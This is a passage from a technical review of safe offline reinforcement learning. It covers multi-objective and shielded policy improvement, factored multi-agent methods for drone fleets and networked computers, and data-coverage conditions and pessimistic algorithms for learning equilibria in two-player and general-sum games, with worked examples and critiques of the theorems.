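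Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, address this last problem by treating each reward or cost as a separate objective. For objective k, let A_k(s, a) be the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the old policy's average choice in that state. The new policy must satisfy, for every objective and in every state,

Σ over a of π(a | s) A_k(s, a) ≥ 0

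Suppose the old policy drives fast or slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has an advantage of +2 for deliveries and −1 for safety, and driving slowly has −2 and +1. If the advantages were added together, the robot would always drive fast. Under the separate constraints, the probabilities must stay at one half each, because any shift makes one of the objectives worse. The user can still set weights to choose among the policies that satisfy all the constraints.

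Satija and colleagues' multi-objective method also uses the Soft-SPIBB budget. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no objective falls by more than εV_max/(1 − γ). They calculate the advantages from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues replaced such values in their proof with averages of recorded returns, because they did not know how to apply Hoeffding's inequality to the model's values. The multi-objective bound may need the same correction.

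In 100 random grid worlds, the robot had to reach a goal and avoid pits. Maximising a weighted sum of these two objectives often made one of them worse than under the old policy, however much data there was. The multi-objective method made one worse in fewer than 10% of cases, as intended with δ = 0.1. This is good experimental evidence, but the theorem does not explain it, because with γ = 0.99 it allows a loss as large as V_max even at the smallest budget tested, ε = 0.01.

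Satija and colleagues also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two objectives were survival and a penalty for treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for a given type of patient. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, while a policy that weighted both objectives equally did so in 93. Both policies had higher estimated survival scores than the doctors, but these estimates came from the same kind of records, and the researchers warn that the policies are not ready for use.

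The same approach can enforce an absolute limit on a cost. The algorithm combines an estimate of the old policy's cost with a bound on how much the new policy could change that cost, and returns no solution if it cannot meet the limit.

### A shield built from the log

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a method that uses a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions from the choices open to a policy. Calculating a shield usually requires a known model of everything relevant to safety, but this method estimates the transition probabilities from the log. The operator still has to supply the unsafe states, the target states that the agent should reach, and a list of which transitions are possible.

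The method first puts an interval around each estimated transition probability. The half-width, η, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with the number of records of the action in that state as the sample size. The method divides δ equally among the possible transitions, so all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Next, the method calculates each action's worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This is the lowest probability that any transition probabilities inside the intervals would give, assuming the agent takes the safest available action at every later step. The shield allows an action only if this worst-case probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the chance of failure that the operator accepts.

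Suppose δ = 0.1, there are 100 possible transitions, and θ is 20%. Going through a crossing leads either to the target on the far side or to a collision. With 50 records and no collisions, η and the worst-case chance of a collision are both about 28%, so the shield blocks the action. With 200 records and two collisions, the observed rate is 1% and η is about 14%, so the worst case is about 15% and the shield allows the action. The shield can therefore block an action with no recorded collisions and allow one with some, because the first has fewer records.

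The shield also filters the old policy, dividing the probability of blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. In the first example of this section, blocking "go" would raise the probability of waiting from 0.6 to 0.75 and of the detour from 0.1 to 0.25. SPIBB then improves this filtered policy, using only allowed actions. Filtering removes dangerous actions that the plain counting rule would copy from the old policy. But the filtered policy did not collect the data, and it takes the detour more than twice as often as the old one, even though the detour has only 15 records. The original SPIBB theorem does not directly cover this case.

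The safety guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed action is θ-safe in the true environment. This means that after taking it, the agent could still continue in a way that keeps the chance of failure at or below θ. Galesloot and colleagues call a policy θ-safe if it uses only such actions, but the policy's chance of failure can be much higher than θ. Suppose a robot faces ten crossings in a row, where going straight through each has a 15% chance of a collision and a detour is always safe. With θ = 20% and enough data, the shield allows the robot to go straight at every crossing, because it could take detours from then on. A robot that goes straight at all ten has an 80% chance of a collision. The researchers acknowledge that they made the shield ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable.

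The experiments compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions each and thresholds N∧ between 3 and 7. Three problems had 26 to 64 states, and an agent had to avoid traps, a waterfall or holes in the ice. The fourth was a simplified Pacman game with 117,649 states, where the player had to reach a goal while avoiding two ghosts.

The shield helped most with small datasets, where it improved both the average return and the average of the worst 1% of runs. On the ice, policies trained on little data did not reach the goal with or without the shield, but only the shielded ones avoided the holes. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every dataset size. With enough data, the two versions performed about equally well.

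These results do not confirm the guarantee for small datasets. In the problem with traps, with 50 states, four actions and four possible outcomes per action, an action needs about 120 records before η falls to 20%, so one that could lead straight into a trap cannot pass at θ = 20% with fewer. If no action in a state passes, the method allows those closest to the limit, and the theorem no longer applies. With little data, the advantage probably comes largely from the list of unsafe states and possible transitions, which plain SPIBB does not use. Galesloot and colleagues also judged safety by the return, which is negative only if a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, and did not report how often the shield allowed an action that was not θ-safe.

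A fixed θ causes difficulties with large datasets too. As the intervals narrow, more actions pass the filter, including some riskier than those allowed before. In some of the problems, the filtered old policy became worse. But a strict θ can block actions that carry a small risk and earn a high reward.

### Shielding several robots with a known model

If the operator knows exactly how the robots move, the shield needs no data and no failure probability. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) assumes a deterministic model of all the robots and a backup policy that brakes as hard as possible. Before each step, the algorithm simulates every robot taking its learned action once and then braking. If all the robots would stop without a collision, they take their learned actions.

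Otherwise, the algorithm switches the robots that would crash to braking and simulates again. It repeats the check because a robot that brakes may be hit by the one behind it, which then has to brake too. If the algorithm finds no safe combination, all the robots brake. That is always safe, because the previous step ended in a state from which they could stop. By induction, robots that start from such a state never collide.

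Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation with three or four robots and as many obstacles, over 500 episodes. With four of each, the learned policies alone kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time, although their training had penalised collisions. With the shield, every robot was safe in every episode. The robots reached their goals less often than without it, especially when there were four of them, but much more often than with a simpler shield that made every robot brake whenever one was in danger.

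This certainty depends on an exact model and on control over every robot, and the warehouse operator has neither.

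## A fleet of delivery drones that improves on its old policy

Unlike the warehouse operator, the operator of a drone fleet controls every vehicle, but may have only a log and no exact model. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends SPIBB to this case. A central controller observes all the drones and chooses all their actions. It uses an old policy and a log of that policy in use to try to safely improve the team's return.

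SPIBB could treat the fleet as a single agent that chooses joint actions. With ten actions each, 16 drones have 10¹⁶ joint actions. A log of a million steps contains at most one in ten billion of these, spread over as many as 10⁴¹ possible states. Almost no joint action would appear often enough in any state to reach SPIBB's threshold, so the new policy would copy the old one nearly everywhere, which is safe but brings little improvement.

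### Counting local actions

One drone's action usually has no effect on where a distant drone ends up. A factored transition model uses this by splitting the state into K factors, such as the position of each drone, and giving each factor its own probabilities:

T(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | D₁(s, a)) × … × P_K(s′_K | D_K(s, a))

D_k(s, a) is a label for everything that affects factor k. Situations with the same label have the same probabilities for factor k, so the algorithm can pool their records. The operator has to supply the labels. A joint action counts as well recorded in a state if each of its K labels has enough records to meet a threshold.

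Simão and Spaan developed this way of counting for a single agent in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*. Their bound grows with the number of parameters in the factored model instead of the number of states, and their method needed up to about ten times fewer samples. Bianchi and colleagues apply the same way of counting to the actions of individual team members.

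Suppose three drones hover in a row, and each can advance or wait. Each drone's next position depends only on its own action. If two neighbours both advance, they fly too close together and incur a penalty, but they still reach their cells. The log contains 60 records of this situation, and the threshold is 20.

| | Advance | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Drone 2 | 25 | 35 |
| Drone 3 | 10 | 50 |

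If the drones chose independently, even the most common joint action would appear only about 15 times, so none of the eight would reach the threshold. With local counts, only drone 3's "advance" is below the threshold. The four joint actions in which drone 3 waits therefore have enough records, and the other four keep their old probabilities. The local counts can also include records from times when the other drones were elsewhere, which raises them.

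Wrong labels can make a dangerous action look well recorded. In the earlier narrow-gap example, the log showed each drone going through many times, but never both at once. If the label includes both drones' actions, "both go" has a count of zero and keeps its old probability. If the operator instead assumes that the drones move independently, the algorithm uses the many records of each drone going and predicts that both will get through. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, study how a single agent can learn the structure from data.

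### Choosing a joint action by passing messages

The algorithm still has to find the best of a huge number of joint actions. For this it uses a coordination graph, which has a node for each drone and a link between any two drones whose payoffs depend on each other. The value of a joint action is then a sum over drones and links:

Q(a) = Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ over links of Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Even if all 16 drones were linked, this would take only 12,160 numbers per state. Because it has a term for each linked pair, it can represent two actions that are safe separately but disastrous together, which the sums in the earlier drone study could not.

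The algorithm estimates these numbers by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real step, it simulates many futures in the model it built from the log, and averages the returns that followed each action and each pair of actions. An exploration bonus makes it try actions it has rarely simulated. It plans only for states the fleet can reach from its current state, so it never has to list all 10⁴¹.

Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, combined tree search with a method called Max-Plus, in which linked drones exchange messages. The message from drone i to drone j gives, for each action that j might take, the best total that i and the drones behind it could then achieve:

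μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + messages to i from its other neighbours ]

After several rounds, each drone takes the action with the highest sum of its own value and its incoming messages.

In the example, suppose advancing is worth 5 to drones 1 and 3 and 8 to drone 2. Waiting is worth nothing, and two neighbours that both advance lose 10. If drone 2 advances, drone 1 does best to wait, so its message for that case is 0. If drone 2 waits, drone 1 can advance, so its message is 5. Drone 3 sends the same numbers. Drone 2 compares 8 + 0 + 0 for advancing with 0 + 5 + 5 for waiting, and waits. Drones 1 and 3 advance, for a total of 10.

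Bianchi and colleagues' version, Constrained Max-Plus, searches over only well-recorded local actions. Drone 3 can therefore only wait, so its message is 0 in both cases. Drone 2 now compares 8 with 5 and advances, while the other two wait.

To preserve the old probabilities of poorly recorded actions, the algorithm first draws a joint action from the old policy. If any drone's action in that draw is poorly recorded, the whole fleet carries out the joint action. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it and uses the messages. If drone 3 used to advance one time in six, the fleet still carries out a joint action drawn from the old policy one time in six.

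This rule limits the improvement in large fleets. If each of 16 drones independently has a 5% chance of drawing a poorly recorded action at each step, at least one will draw such an action in 56% of steps, and all 16 will then follow the old policy.

Read literally, the published definition of a well-recorded local action is stricter than the one in this example, because it requires every joint action that contains the local action to be well recorded. Drone 3's rare action would then rule out both actions of drones 1 and 2. An illustration in the paper, in which each agent has its own factor, suggests that the intended check covers only the agent's own records.

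Variable elimination is an exact alternative to Max-Plus. It removes one drone at a time and stores that drone's best response to every combination of its neighbours' actions. This links the neighbours to each other, so the tables can become very large. If each drone has ten actions, removing one with six neighbours requires a table of a million entries. In a test by Choudhury and colleagues with eight drones, variable elimination took about 40 seconds, compared with one second for Max-Plus.

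### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem has the same form as SPIBB's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected team return is no more than ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = 4εV_max / (1 − γ) − predicted improvement

Here ε limits the total error in the estimated next-state probabilities of any well-recorded joint action. To achieve a given ε, each label of factor k needs at least

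m_k = (2K² / ε²) × ln( L × 2^|S_k| / δ )

records, where L is the total number of labels and |S_k| is the number of values that factor k can take. The K² is there because the errors of the K factors add up, so each factor may contribute only ε/K.

One of the test problems has eight computers in a ring, each with nine possible conditions and two actions, and a discount factor of 0.9. If each computer can earn at most 1 per step, V_max is 80. Suppose the operator accepts a loss of 1.2, a tenth of the old policy's return, with δ = 5%, and the model predicts no improvement. SPIBB would then need about 420 trillion records for each of 11 billion combinations of joint state and joint action. If each computer's next condition depends only on its own condition and action and its neighbours' status, factored counting needs about 15 billion records for each of 1,296 labels.

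This is a large reduction, but the requirement is still far too large to meet. Even if the model predicted a gain of 10, ruling out any loss would take about 215 million records per label. Bianchi and colleagues do not state the thresholds in their experiments. Their method improved on the old policy with only five trajectories, so the thresholds must have been much lower than these. In the drone experiments γ is 1, which makes the denominator in ζ zero, so the theorem gives no bound.

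The proof also depends on several conditions:

- The operator knows the correct factorisation of the transitions, and the value function really is a sum over the coordination graph.
- The number of simulations grows without limit. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* proves that a single-agent version then converges to SPIBB's policy. The multi-agent experiments used 100 or 1,000 simulations.
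- The message passing finds the best joint action. For Max-Plus, researchers have proved this only for graphs without cycles. Variable elimination works on any graph.
- The exploration rule acts on each part of the graph separately.

Nobody has proved the last condition. The condition matters because the search values a local action by the average return of the simulations that included it. If drone 1 advances mostly in simulations where drone 2 waits, advancing gets some of the credit for drone 2's waiting. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, prove that such averages lead to the best joint action if the parts of the graph share no agents and the simulations choose the actions in each part independently. They also say that the usual exploration rule cannot be shown to choose independently, though they expect it to come close.

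If a drone has two neighbours in a coordination graph, two links share that drone. For this case, Amato and Oliehoek have a weaker result, which requires the shared agents' actions to have little effect on the value. Bianchi and colleagues cite their good experimental returns as support for this condition. But high returns are only weak evidence that the search converged, because a planner can beat a mediocre old policy even with quite inaccurate values.

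The drones' graph, which links drones that are close together or have the same destination, also has cycles. When 16 drones share four destinations, at least four drones must have the same destination, and the links among them form cycles. A graph of eight drones without cycles has at most seven links, or an average of 1.75 neighbours per drone. Choudhury and colleagues measured an average of 2.4. The ring of computers is also a cycle. Of the networks in the experiments, only a star, in which every computer connects to a central one, meets the condition for Max-Plus.

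If the search fails to find the best joint action, the fleet still departs from the old policy only where the data are sufficient, but it may choose a worse action there than the old policy would have. The predicted improvement in ζ is then negative, and the permitted loss grows. An operator could check for this by running both policies many times in the estimated model, without putting any drone at risk.

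### Results for networked computers

Each computer in the network can be good, faulty or dead, and a dead one makes its neighbours more likely to die. An agent can reboot its computer, which repairs it but loses any running process. The team earns a reward for each process that finishes.

With eight computers in a ring, the new policy had an average return of about 22, compared with 12 for the old one. A tree search that counted joint actions reached only about 13, even with ten times as many simulations. Other safe policy improvement methods could not handle more than three computers. With 24 or 32, only Constrained Max-Plus improved on the old policy. The version with variable elimination was already too slow at 16. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to its exponential complexity, but each computer removed from a ring has only two neighbours, however long the ring is. Choudhury and colleagues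 had run variable elimination on a ring of 32 in about 35 seconds, so the problem is probably in the implementation.

The researchers tested the constraint's effect by running the same planner without it. With only five trajectories from the ring of eight, the unconstrained planner's average return was 10.9, lower than the old policy's, while the constrained planner's was 13.1. With 50,000 trajectories, both reached about 22. The average over the worst 15% of runs showed the same pattern.

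For a star of 16 computers, the old policy had an average return of 21.2, and 19.4 over the worst 15% of runs. The planners compared as follows:

| Trajectories | Constrained, average | Unconstrained, average | Unconstrained, worst 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| 10,000 | 37.1 | 38.9 | almost 36 |

The constrained planner's worst 15% was at least as good as the old policy's at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the constraint reduced return somewhat because it kept the fleet on the old policy in situations where the unconstrained planner could improve on it.

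These averages come from 100 runs per dataset size, not from many repeated datasets like those in the SPIBB experiments. They show that the constraint helped on the logs used, but they don't measure the error rate.

### Results for delivery drones

In the drone problem from Choudhury and colleagues, drones start at random cells of a grid and fly to four regions, where they board ground vehicles. Drones earn a reward of 1,000 for boarding and other rewards for getting closer to their destination. They incur penalties for colliding and for trying to board in the same region at the same time.

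The average return rose from 457.7 to 655.6 with eight drones and from 454.2 to 748.1 with 16. These figures combine all rewards and penalties, so they do not show how many more drones boarded. No other safe policy improvement method could handle problems of this size, so the only comparisons are with the old policy and the unconstrained planner.

The test with little data is harder to interpret. With 50 trajectories from eight drones, the constrained planner averaged a return of 412.1 and the unconstrained one 372.1. Bianchi and colleagues call 412.1 similar to the old policy's return, which they show only in a graph. But in their other test with eight drones, the old policy averaged 457.7. If that is its true average, the new policy was about 10% worse. The difference may be due to chance, since each figure is an average over only 50 runs with random starting positions, or the threshold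 may have let through actions with too few records. With 5,000 trajectories, the constrained planner did better than the old policy both on average and in the worst 15% of runs, while the unconstrained planner still did worse on both measures.

### Why the bound does not limit collisions

The theorem concerns the team's total return, which includes collisions only as penalties. Choudhury and colleagues set the penalty at 10, so one extra boarding outweighs 99 extra collisions. Bianchi and colleagues do not report the number of collisions. In the simulator, two drones that try to enter the same cell stay where they are, undamaged, but real drones might crash.

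The shield of Galesloot and colleagues addresses unsafe states directly, but it is designed for a single agent. Treating the fleet as one agent in order to apply it would bring back the 10¹⁶ joint actions. The pooling method of Engelen and colleagues and the later work by Bianchi and colleagues on scaling up tree search are also for single agents. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, by Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli, lists two open tasks: proving guarantees for neural network policies and trying the methods on real vehicles or robots.

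### Guarantees for agents that share some information

A central controller needs to know the state of every drone. *Scalable Multi-Agent Offline Reinforcement Learning and the Role of Information* (Zamboni, Brunetti and Restelli, 2025) studies teams in which each agent sees only the states of the agents that share information with it. The algorithm is a multi-agent form of fitted Q-iteration. Each agent i learns a function qᵢ of the states it can see and its own action. In each round, the agent fits qᵢ to the usual Q-learning targets, which it calculates from its own records.

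The agents can do this separately, without a record of joint actions. The theorem bounds the shortfall from the best possible team return instead of from an old policy's return. With probability at least 1 − δ, this shortfall is at most a sum of terms for the finite number of rounds, the limited data, the limits of the chosen function class, and the bias from information the agents do not share.

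The published bias term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, which cannot be right. Suppose agent 1 earns a reward if its action matches a coin toss that only agent 2 sees. A central controller would always match it, but agent 1 will match it only half the time, however long it trains. The bias enters the proof again in every round, so its contributions should add up to a lasting error.

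The bound also requires strong data coverage. There must be a constant C such that no policy produces any combination of joint state and joint action more than C times as often as it appears in the data. If 16 drones with ten actions each had collected the data by choosing at random, C would be at least 10¹⁶, because a new policy could always take one particular joint action. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to C. So although the algorithm avoids listing the joint actions when it computes a policy, its guarantee still depends on how many there are.

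Zamboni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated factory with 20 stations that pass products to one another, using 1,000 recorded episodes. Sharing more information generally led to faster production, but sharing too much made the results worse. Telling neighbours only whether a station was busy sped up learning without reducing overall performance. The method optimises production time and sets no separate limit on harm.

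*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) reduces the problem in another way by learning values that depend on a sample of k agents instead of the whole team. An appendix extends the paper's guarantee to learning from historical data that a different policy produced.

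## A two-player game that no amount of recorded data can solve

The drones in the previous section share one return, so none gains from another's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, player two loses whatever player one gains. Player two can be a real competitor or can represent disturbances that player one's policy has to withstand. The value of player one's action depends on every reply available to player two, including replies that the log may not contain. Cui and Du proved that in some of these games no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium from the log, however long the log is.

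### Two games with the same records

Each player chooses once between two actions. The table shows the payoff to player one, which player two tries to keep low.

| | Game 1, b1 | Game 1, b2 | Game 2, b1 | Game 2, b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The games differ only in the payoff for (a2, b1). The log contains only the other three pairs, in equal shares, so both games produce the same log.

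In game 1, b1 is better for player two whatever player one does, and player one's best reply to b1 is a1, so the equilibrium is (a1, b1), with a payoff of 0.25. In game 2, a2 is better for player one whatever player two does, and player two's best reply to a2 is b2, so the equilibrium is (a2, b2), with a payoff of 0.75. The log contains both pairs, but there is no way to tell from it which is the equilibrium.

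Suppose an algorithm returns policies in which player one takes a1 with probability p and player two takes b1 with probability q. The equilibrium gap is the most player one could get against q, minus the least to which player two could hold player one's payoff against p. In game 1, player one could get 0.5 − 0.25q by always taking a1, and player two could hold the payoff to 0.25p by always taking b1. So

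gap in game 1 ≥ 0.5 − 0.25(p + q)

In game 2, player one could get 0.75 + 0.25q by always taking a2, and player two could hold the payoff to 0.75 − 0.25p by always taking b2. So

gap in game 2 ≥ 0.25(p + q)

The two right-hand sides add up to 0.5, so for any p and q the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games. No rule can therefore guarantee a gap below 0.25, and choosing each action half the time gives both players a gap of exactly 0.25 in both games. The same lower bound applies to the average gap of an algorithm that picks p and q at random. More data cannot help, because every further record repeats one of three payoffs that the learner already knows.

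Cui and Du extend the example to any number of actions and steps. It also works in turn-based games, where player two sees player one's action before replying.

### A floor without an equilibrium

Now suppose an operator has the same log but controls only player one. A pessimistic learner values the missing pair at 0, the lowest possible payoff. By that estimate a2 could yield 0, so the learner chooses a1, which yields at least 0.25 whatever player two does. This guarantee holds in both games because it depends only on payoffs in the log, which contains a1 with both of player two's actions. No other policy guarantees more across the two games, since taking a1 with probability p guarantees only 0.25p in game 1.

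This caution hurts player one in game 2, where a2 would have secured 0.75. But the half-and-half policy, which has the smallest worst-case gap, secures only 0.125 in game 1. If player two is also pessimistic, it values the missing pair at 1 and chooses b2, which keeps the payoff at or below 0.75. The resulting pair (a1, b2) has a gap of 0.5 in both games, twice the smallest achievable. Minimising the worst-case gap and maximising the guaranteed payoff therefore lead to different policies.

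The floor is usually more useful for safety than the gap, because the gap measures how much the players could gain by deviating, while the floor limits how badly player one can do. That limit applies to harm only if the payoff measures it. An operator can certify a floor above the minimum if the log covers one decent policy against everything the opponent can do, even if that policy isn't part of any equilibrium.

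### Three kinds of data coverage

A log covers a pair of policies if every state and joint action that the pair can produce has some chance of appearing in the data. Let μ\* and ν\* be the equilibrium policies of players one and two. Cui and Du compare three conditions:

- Single-policy coverage: the log covers the equilibrium pair (μ\*, ν\*).
- Unilateral coverage: the log covers μ\* against every policy of player two, and ν\* against every policy of player one.
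- Uniform coverage: the log covers every joint action in every state, at every time step.

When each player has ten actions and chooses once, these conditions require the data to include 1, 19 and 100 joint actions respectively if neither player randomises at the equilibrium. If the equilibrium mixes all the actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, all three conditions require every joint action. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which studies logs containing corrupted data, describes uniform coverage as rarely possible in practice.

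With a single agent, the log only needs to cover an optimal policy. Given enough data, a pessimistic learner estimates that policy's value accurately and does not overrate any other policy, so the policy it picks is nearly as good as the optimal one. The log can leave out other actions because no policy that uses them can do better than the optimal one.

In a game, the value of a policy depends on the opponent's reply. Player one's best action in game 2 is a2, and the log includes its payoff of 0.75 against b2. But to know that a2 is safe, player one also needs its payoff against b1, which is missing from the log. Not every missing entry matters. If the log lacked (a2, b2) instead, a learner could still identify (a1, b1) as an equilibrium of game 1, because reaching (a2, b2) from (a1, b1) requires both players to deviate at once.

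The log in the example is missing only one of the joint actions that unilateral coverage requires. Cui and Du conclude that no weaker coverage condition is enough for every zero-sum game, and they give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium whenever unilateral coverage holds. An operator who controls only player one needs only half of the condition, because the proof for player one's policy uses only the coverage of μ\* against every policy of player two. This is why pessimism finds the right action in game 1 but not in game 2.

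### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

The algorithm is called Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration. It handles games of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The simpler of its two versions works as follows:

1. Split the log at random into H equal parts and use a separate part for each time step, so that the estimates for different steps do not depend on each other.
2. Start with the last time step. For each state and joint action, estimate the probability of each next state by its observed proportion.
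3. Compute a low and a high estimate of the value of each joint action:

   low = reward + average low value of the next state − margin

   high = reward + average high value of the next state + margin

   margin = 4H √( ln(HSAB/δ) / number of records )

Here S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of actions of players one and two. Replace a negative low estimate with 0, and cap the high estimate at the number of steps left.
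4. In each state, the low estimates form a payoff table like the ones above. Find its equilibrium, use player one's equilibrium strategy as player one's policy, and use the equilibrium payoff as the state's low value. Do the same with the high estimates to get player two's policy and the state's high value.
5. Move back one time step and repeat until the first step is done.

The high estimates are pessimistic for player two, who loses what player one gains. A joint action without records gets a low estimate of 0 and a high estimate set to the maximum possible value. In the two-game example with δ = 5%, the algorithm settles on a1 and b2 once each recorded pair has about 1,120 records.

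With probability at least 1 − δ, the average return of player one's policy against any opponent is at least the low value of the starting state. An operator can compute this lower bound from the log without knowing the equilibrium.

The second version uses margins that depend on the variance, as in the empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors, its policies satisfy

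gap ≤ √( C\* S A B H³ / n )

where n is the number of recorded runs. C\* measures how well the log covers the deviations. Suppose one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything at all. C\* is the largest factor by which this can make any state and joint action more frequent than in the log. If a game has several equilibria, C\* refers to the one that the log covers best. Without unilateral coverage C\* is infinite. The simpler version has H⁵ in place of H³.

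For two robots with five actions each, in a problem with 100 states, 20 steps and a C\* of 50, the expression under the root is 50 × 100 × 25 × 8,000, or a billion, divided by n. The theorem applies only if n is at least C\*SABH⁴, which is 20 billion runs here. With that many runs, the formula gives a gap of 0.22, on returns that lie between 0 and 20. The formula would give a gap of 1 at about a billion runs and 0.5 at about four billion, but the theorem doesn't cover datasets that small.

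Lower bounds show that the dependence on C\*, S and H cannot be improved. In turn-based games the factor AB disappears, because those games always have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Cui and Du left open whether AB could also be reduced when the players move at the same time.

### Bounds for whole policies

The factor AB arises because the algorithm subtracts a separate margin for every joint action. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) replaces this factor with A + B by computing one margin for a whole joint policy.

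Suppose a joint policy chooses each of 100 joint actions with equal probability, and the log contains 100 records of each. If each action's estimate is lowered by its own margin, that margin is proportional to 1/√100, or 0.1, and averaging the 100 pessimistic estimates leaves the margin at 0.1. A margin computed directly for the average is proportional to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, because it uses all 10,000 records and the errors of the 100 estimates partly cancel. Computing the margin this way helps only with policies that randomise. A single agent never needs to randomise, but a player in a game often must.

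The same idea extends to general-sum games, where any number of agents have interests that are neither identical nor completely opposed. For each joint policy, the method takes an optimistic estimate of what each agent could get by switching to its best response, subtracts a pessimistic estimate of what it gets under the joint policy, and adds up the differences. This total is an upper bound on the equilibrium gap, and the method returns the policy with the smallest total. Cui and Du prove that unilateral coverage is again sufficient, and that the data needed grow with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product. For 16 agents with ten actions each, the sum is 160 and the product is 10¹⁶. If the operator limits the search to a finite list of policies, the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the list's length.

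The coverage constant can reintroduce the product of the agents' action counts. As with the 16 drones in the previous section, the constant is at least 10¹⁶ if the agents chose at random during recording and the equilibrium always uses one particular joint action. The constant is small only if the log shows most agents already playing close to the equilibrium while one at a time tries something else. In a one-step game where the equilibrium is a single joint action, a log covering 145 joint actions would be enough.

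### Coverage of an unknown equilibrium

To check for unilateral coverage, an operator has to know the equilibrium, which the algorithm is supposed to find. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum" and argue that it makes the condition circular.

The objection does not affect the proofs, because Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration runs without C\* and its floor holds whether or not coverage is good. But an operator cannot use the error rate to decide in advance whether a log is large enough. Single-agent theory has the same difficulty, because its coverage condition refers to an unknown optimal policy. One alternative is to assess only the policy an algorithm returns, as *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) does with a certificate for its chosen candidate.

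Chen and Zhang instead define coverage relative to a reference policy that the operator knows, such as the behaviour policy. The log must cover every case in which one agent deviates and the others follow the reference. If the agents collected the data by following the reference independently of one another, and each took every action with probability at least 0.05, the coverage constant is at most 1/0.05 = 20.

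### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

To make this kind of coverage sufficient, the learned policies have to stay near the reference. Each agent i therefore maximises

expected payoff − (1/η) × KL(πᵢ ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are the same, and infinite if the policy takes an action that the reference never takes. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best response gives each action a probability proportional to

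reference probability × exp(η × estimated payoff)

Suppose a robot drove through a busy crossing 1% of the time and waited otherwise, and the estimated payoff of driving through is 1 higher than that of waiting. The new probability of driving through is 2.7% with η = 1 and 60% with η = 5. These methods do not lower the estimate for an action with few records, so a single record whose payoff was high by chance can have a large effect when η is high.

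*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* proves that the gap in the penalised game shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The algorithm estimates the payoffs and returns an exact equilibrium of the estimated penalised game, where every agent plays its best response. An error in the estimated payoffs therefore has the same first-order effect on an agent's current value as on its best-response value, so the two effects cancel. Only squared errors remain, and these shrink as 1/n.

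The result covers single-step games and assumes that the equilibrium can be computed, although computing it is intractable in general. The paper also gives a practical algorithm for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the agents and none of them gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it. The algorithm's error shrinks only as 1/√n, and robots from different manufacturers would need a common signal to use this equilibrium.

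Policies can have a small gap in the penalised game and a large gap in the original one. Suppose the reference policies in the two-game example choose each action half the time, and η = 1. If the players keep these policies, the true gap is 0.25, but the penalised gap is about 0.03 in both games because the penalty cancels most of what a player could gain by deviating.

If the reference takes every action with probability at least 0.05, the penalty for switching to a single action is at most ln(20)/η, or about 3/η. An agent at an exact equilibrium of the penalised game could still gain up to that much in the original game. A larger η reduces this amount but requires more data. For m agents with coverage constant C, the bound on the penalised gap is proportional to mηC exp(ηm)/n. The table shows both effects for two agents with payoffs between 0 and 1 and C = 20.

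| η | Largest gain the penalty can cancel, per agent | Records at which the bound reaches 1, leaving out constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 48,000 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10²⁹ |

No agent can gain more than 1 in such a game, so the theorem gives a useful bound on true gains only when η is above 3, and at those values it requires a great deal of data.

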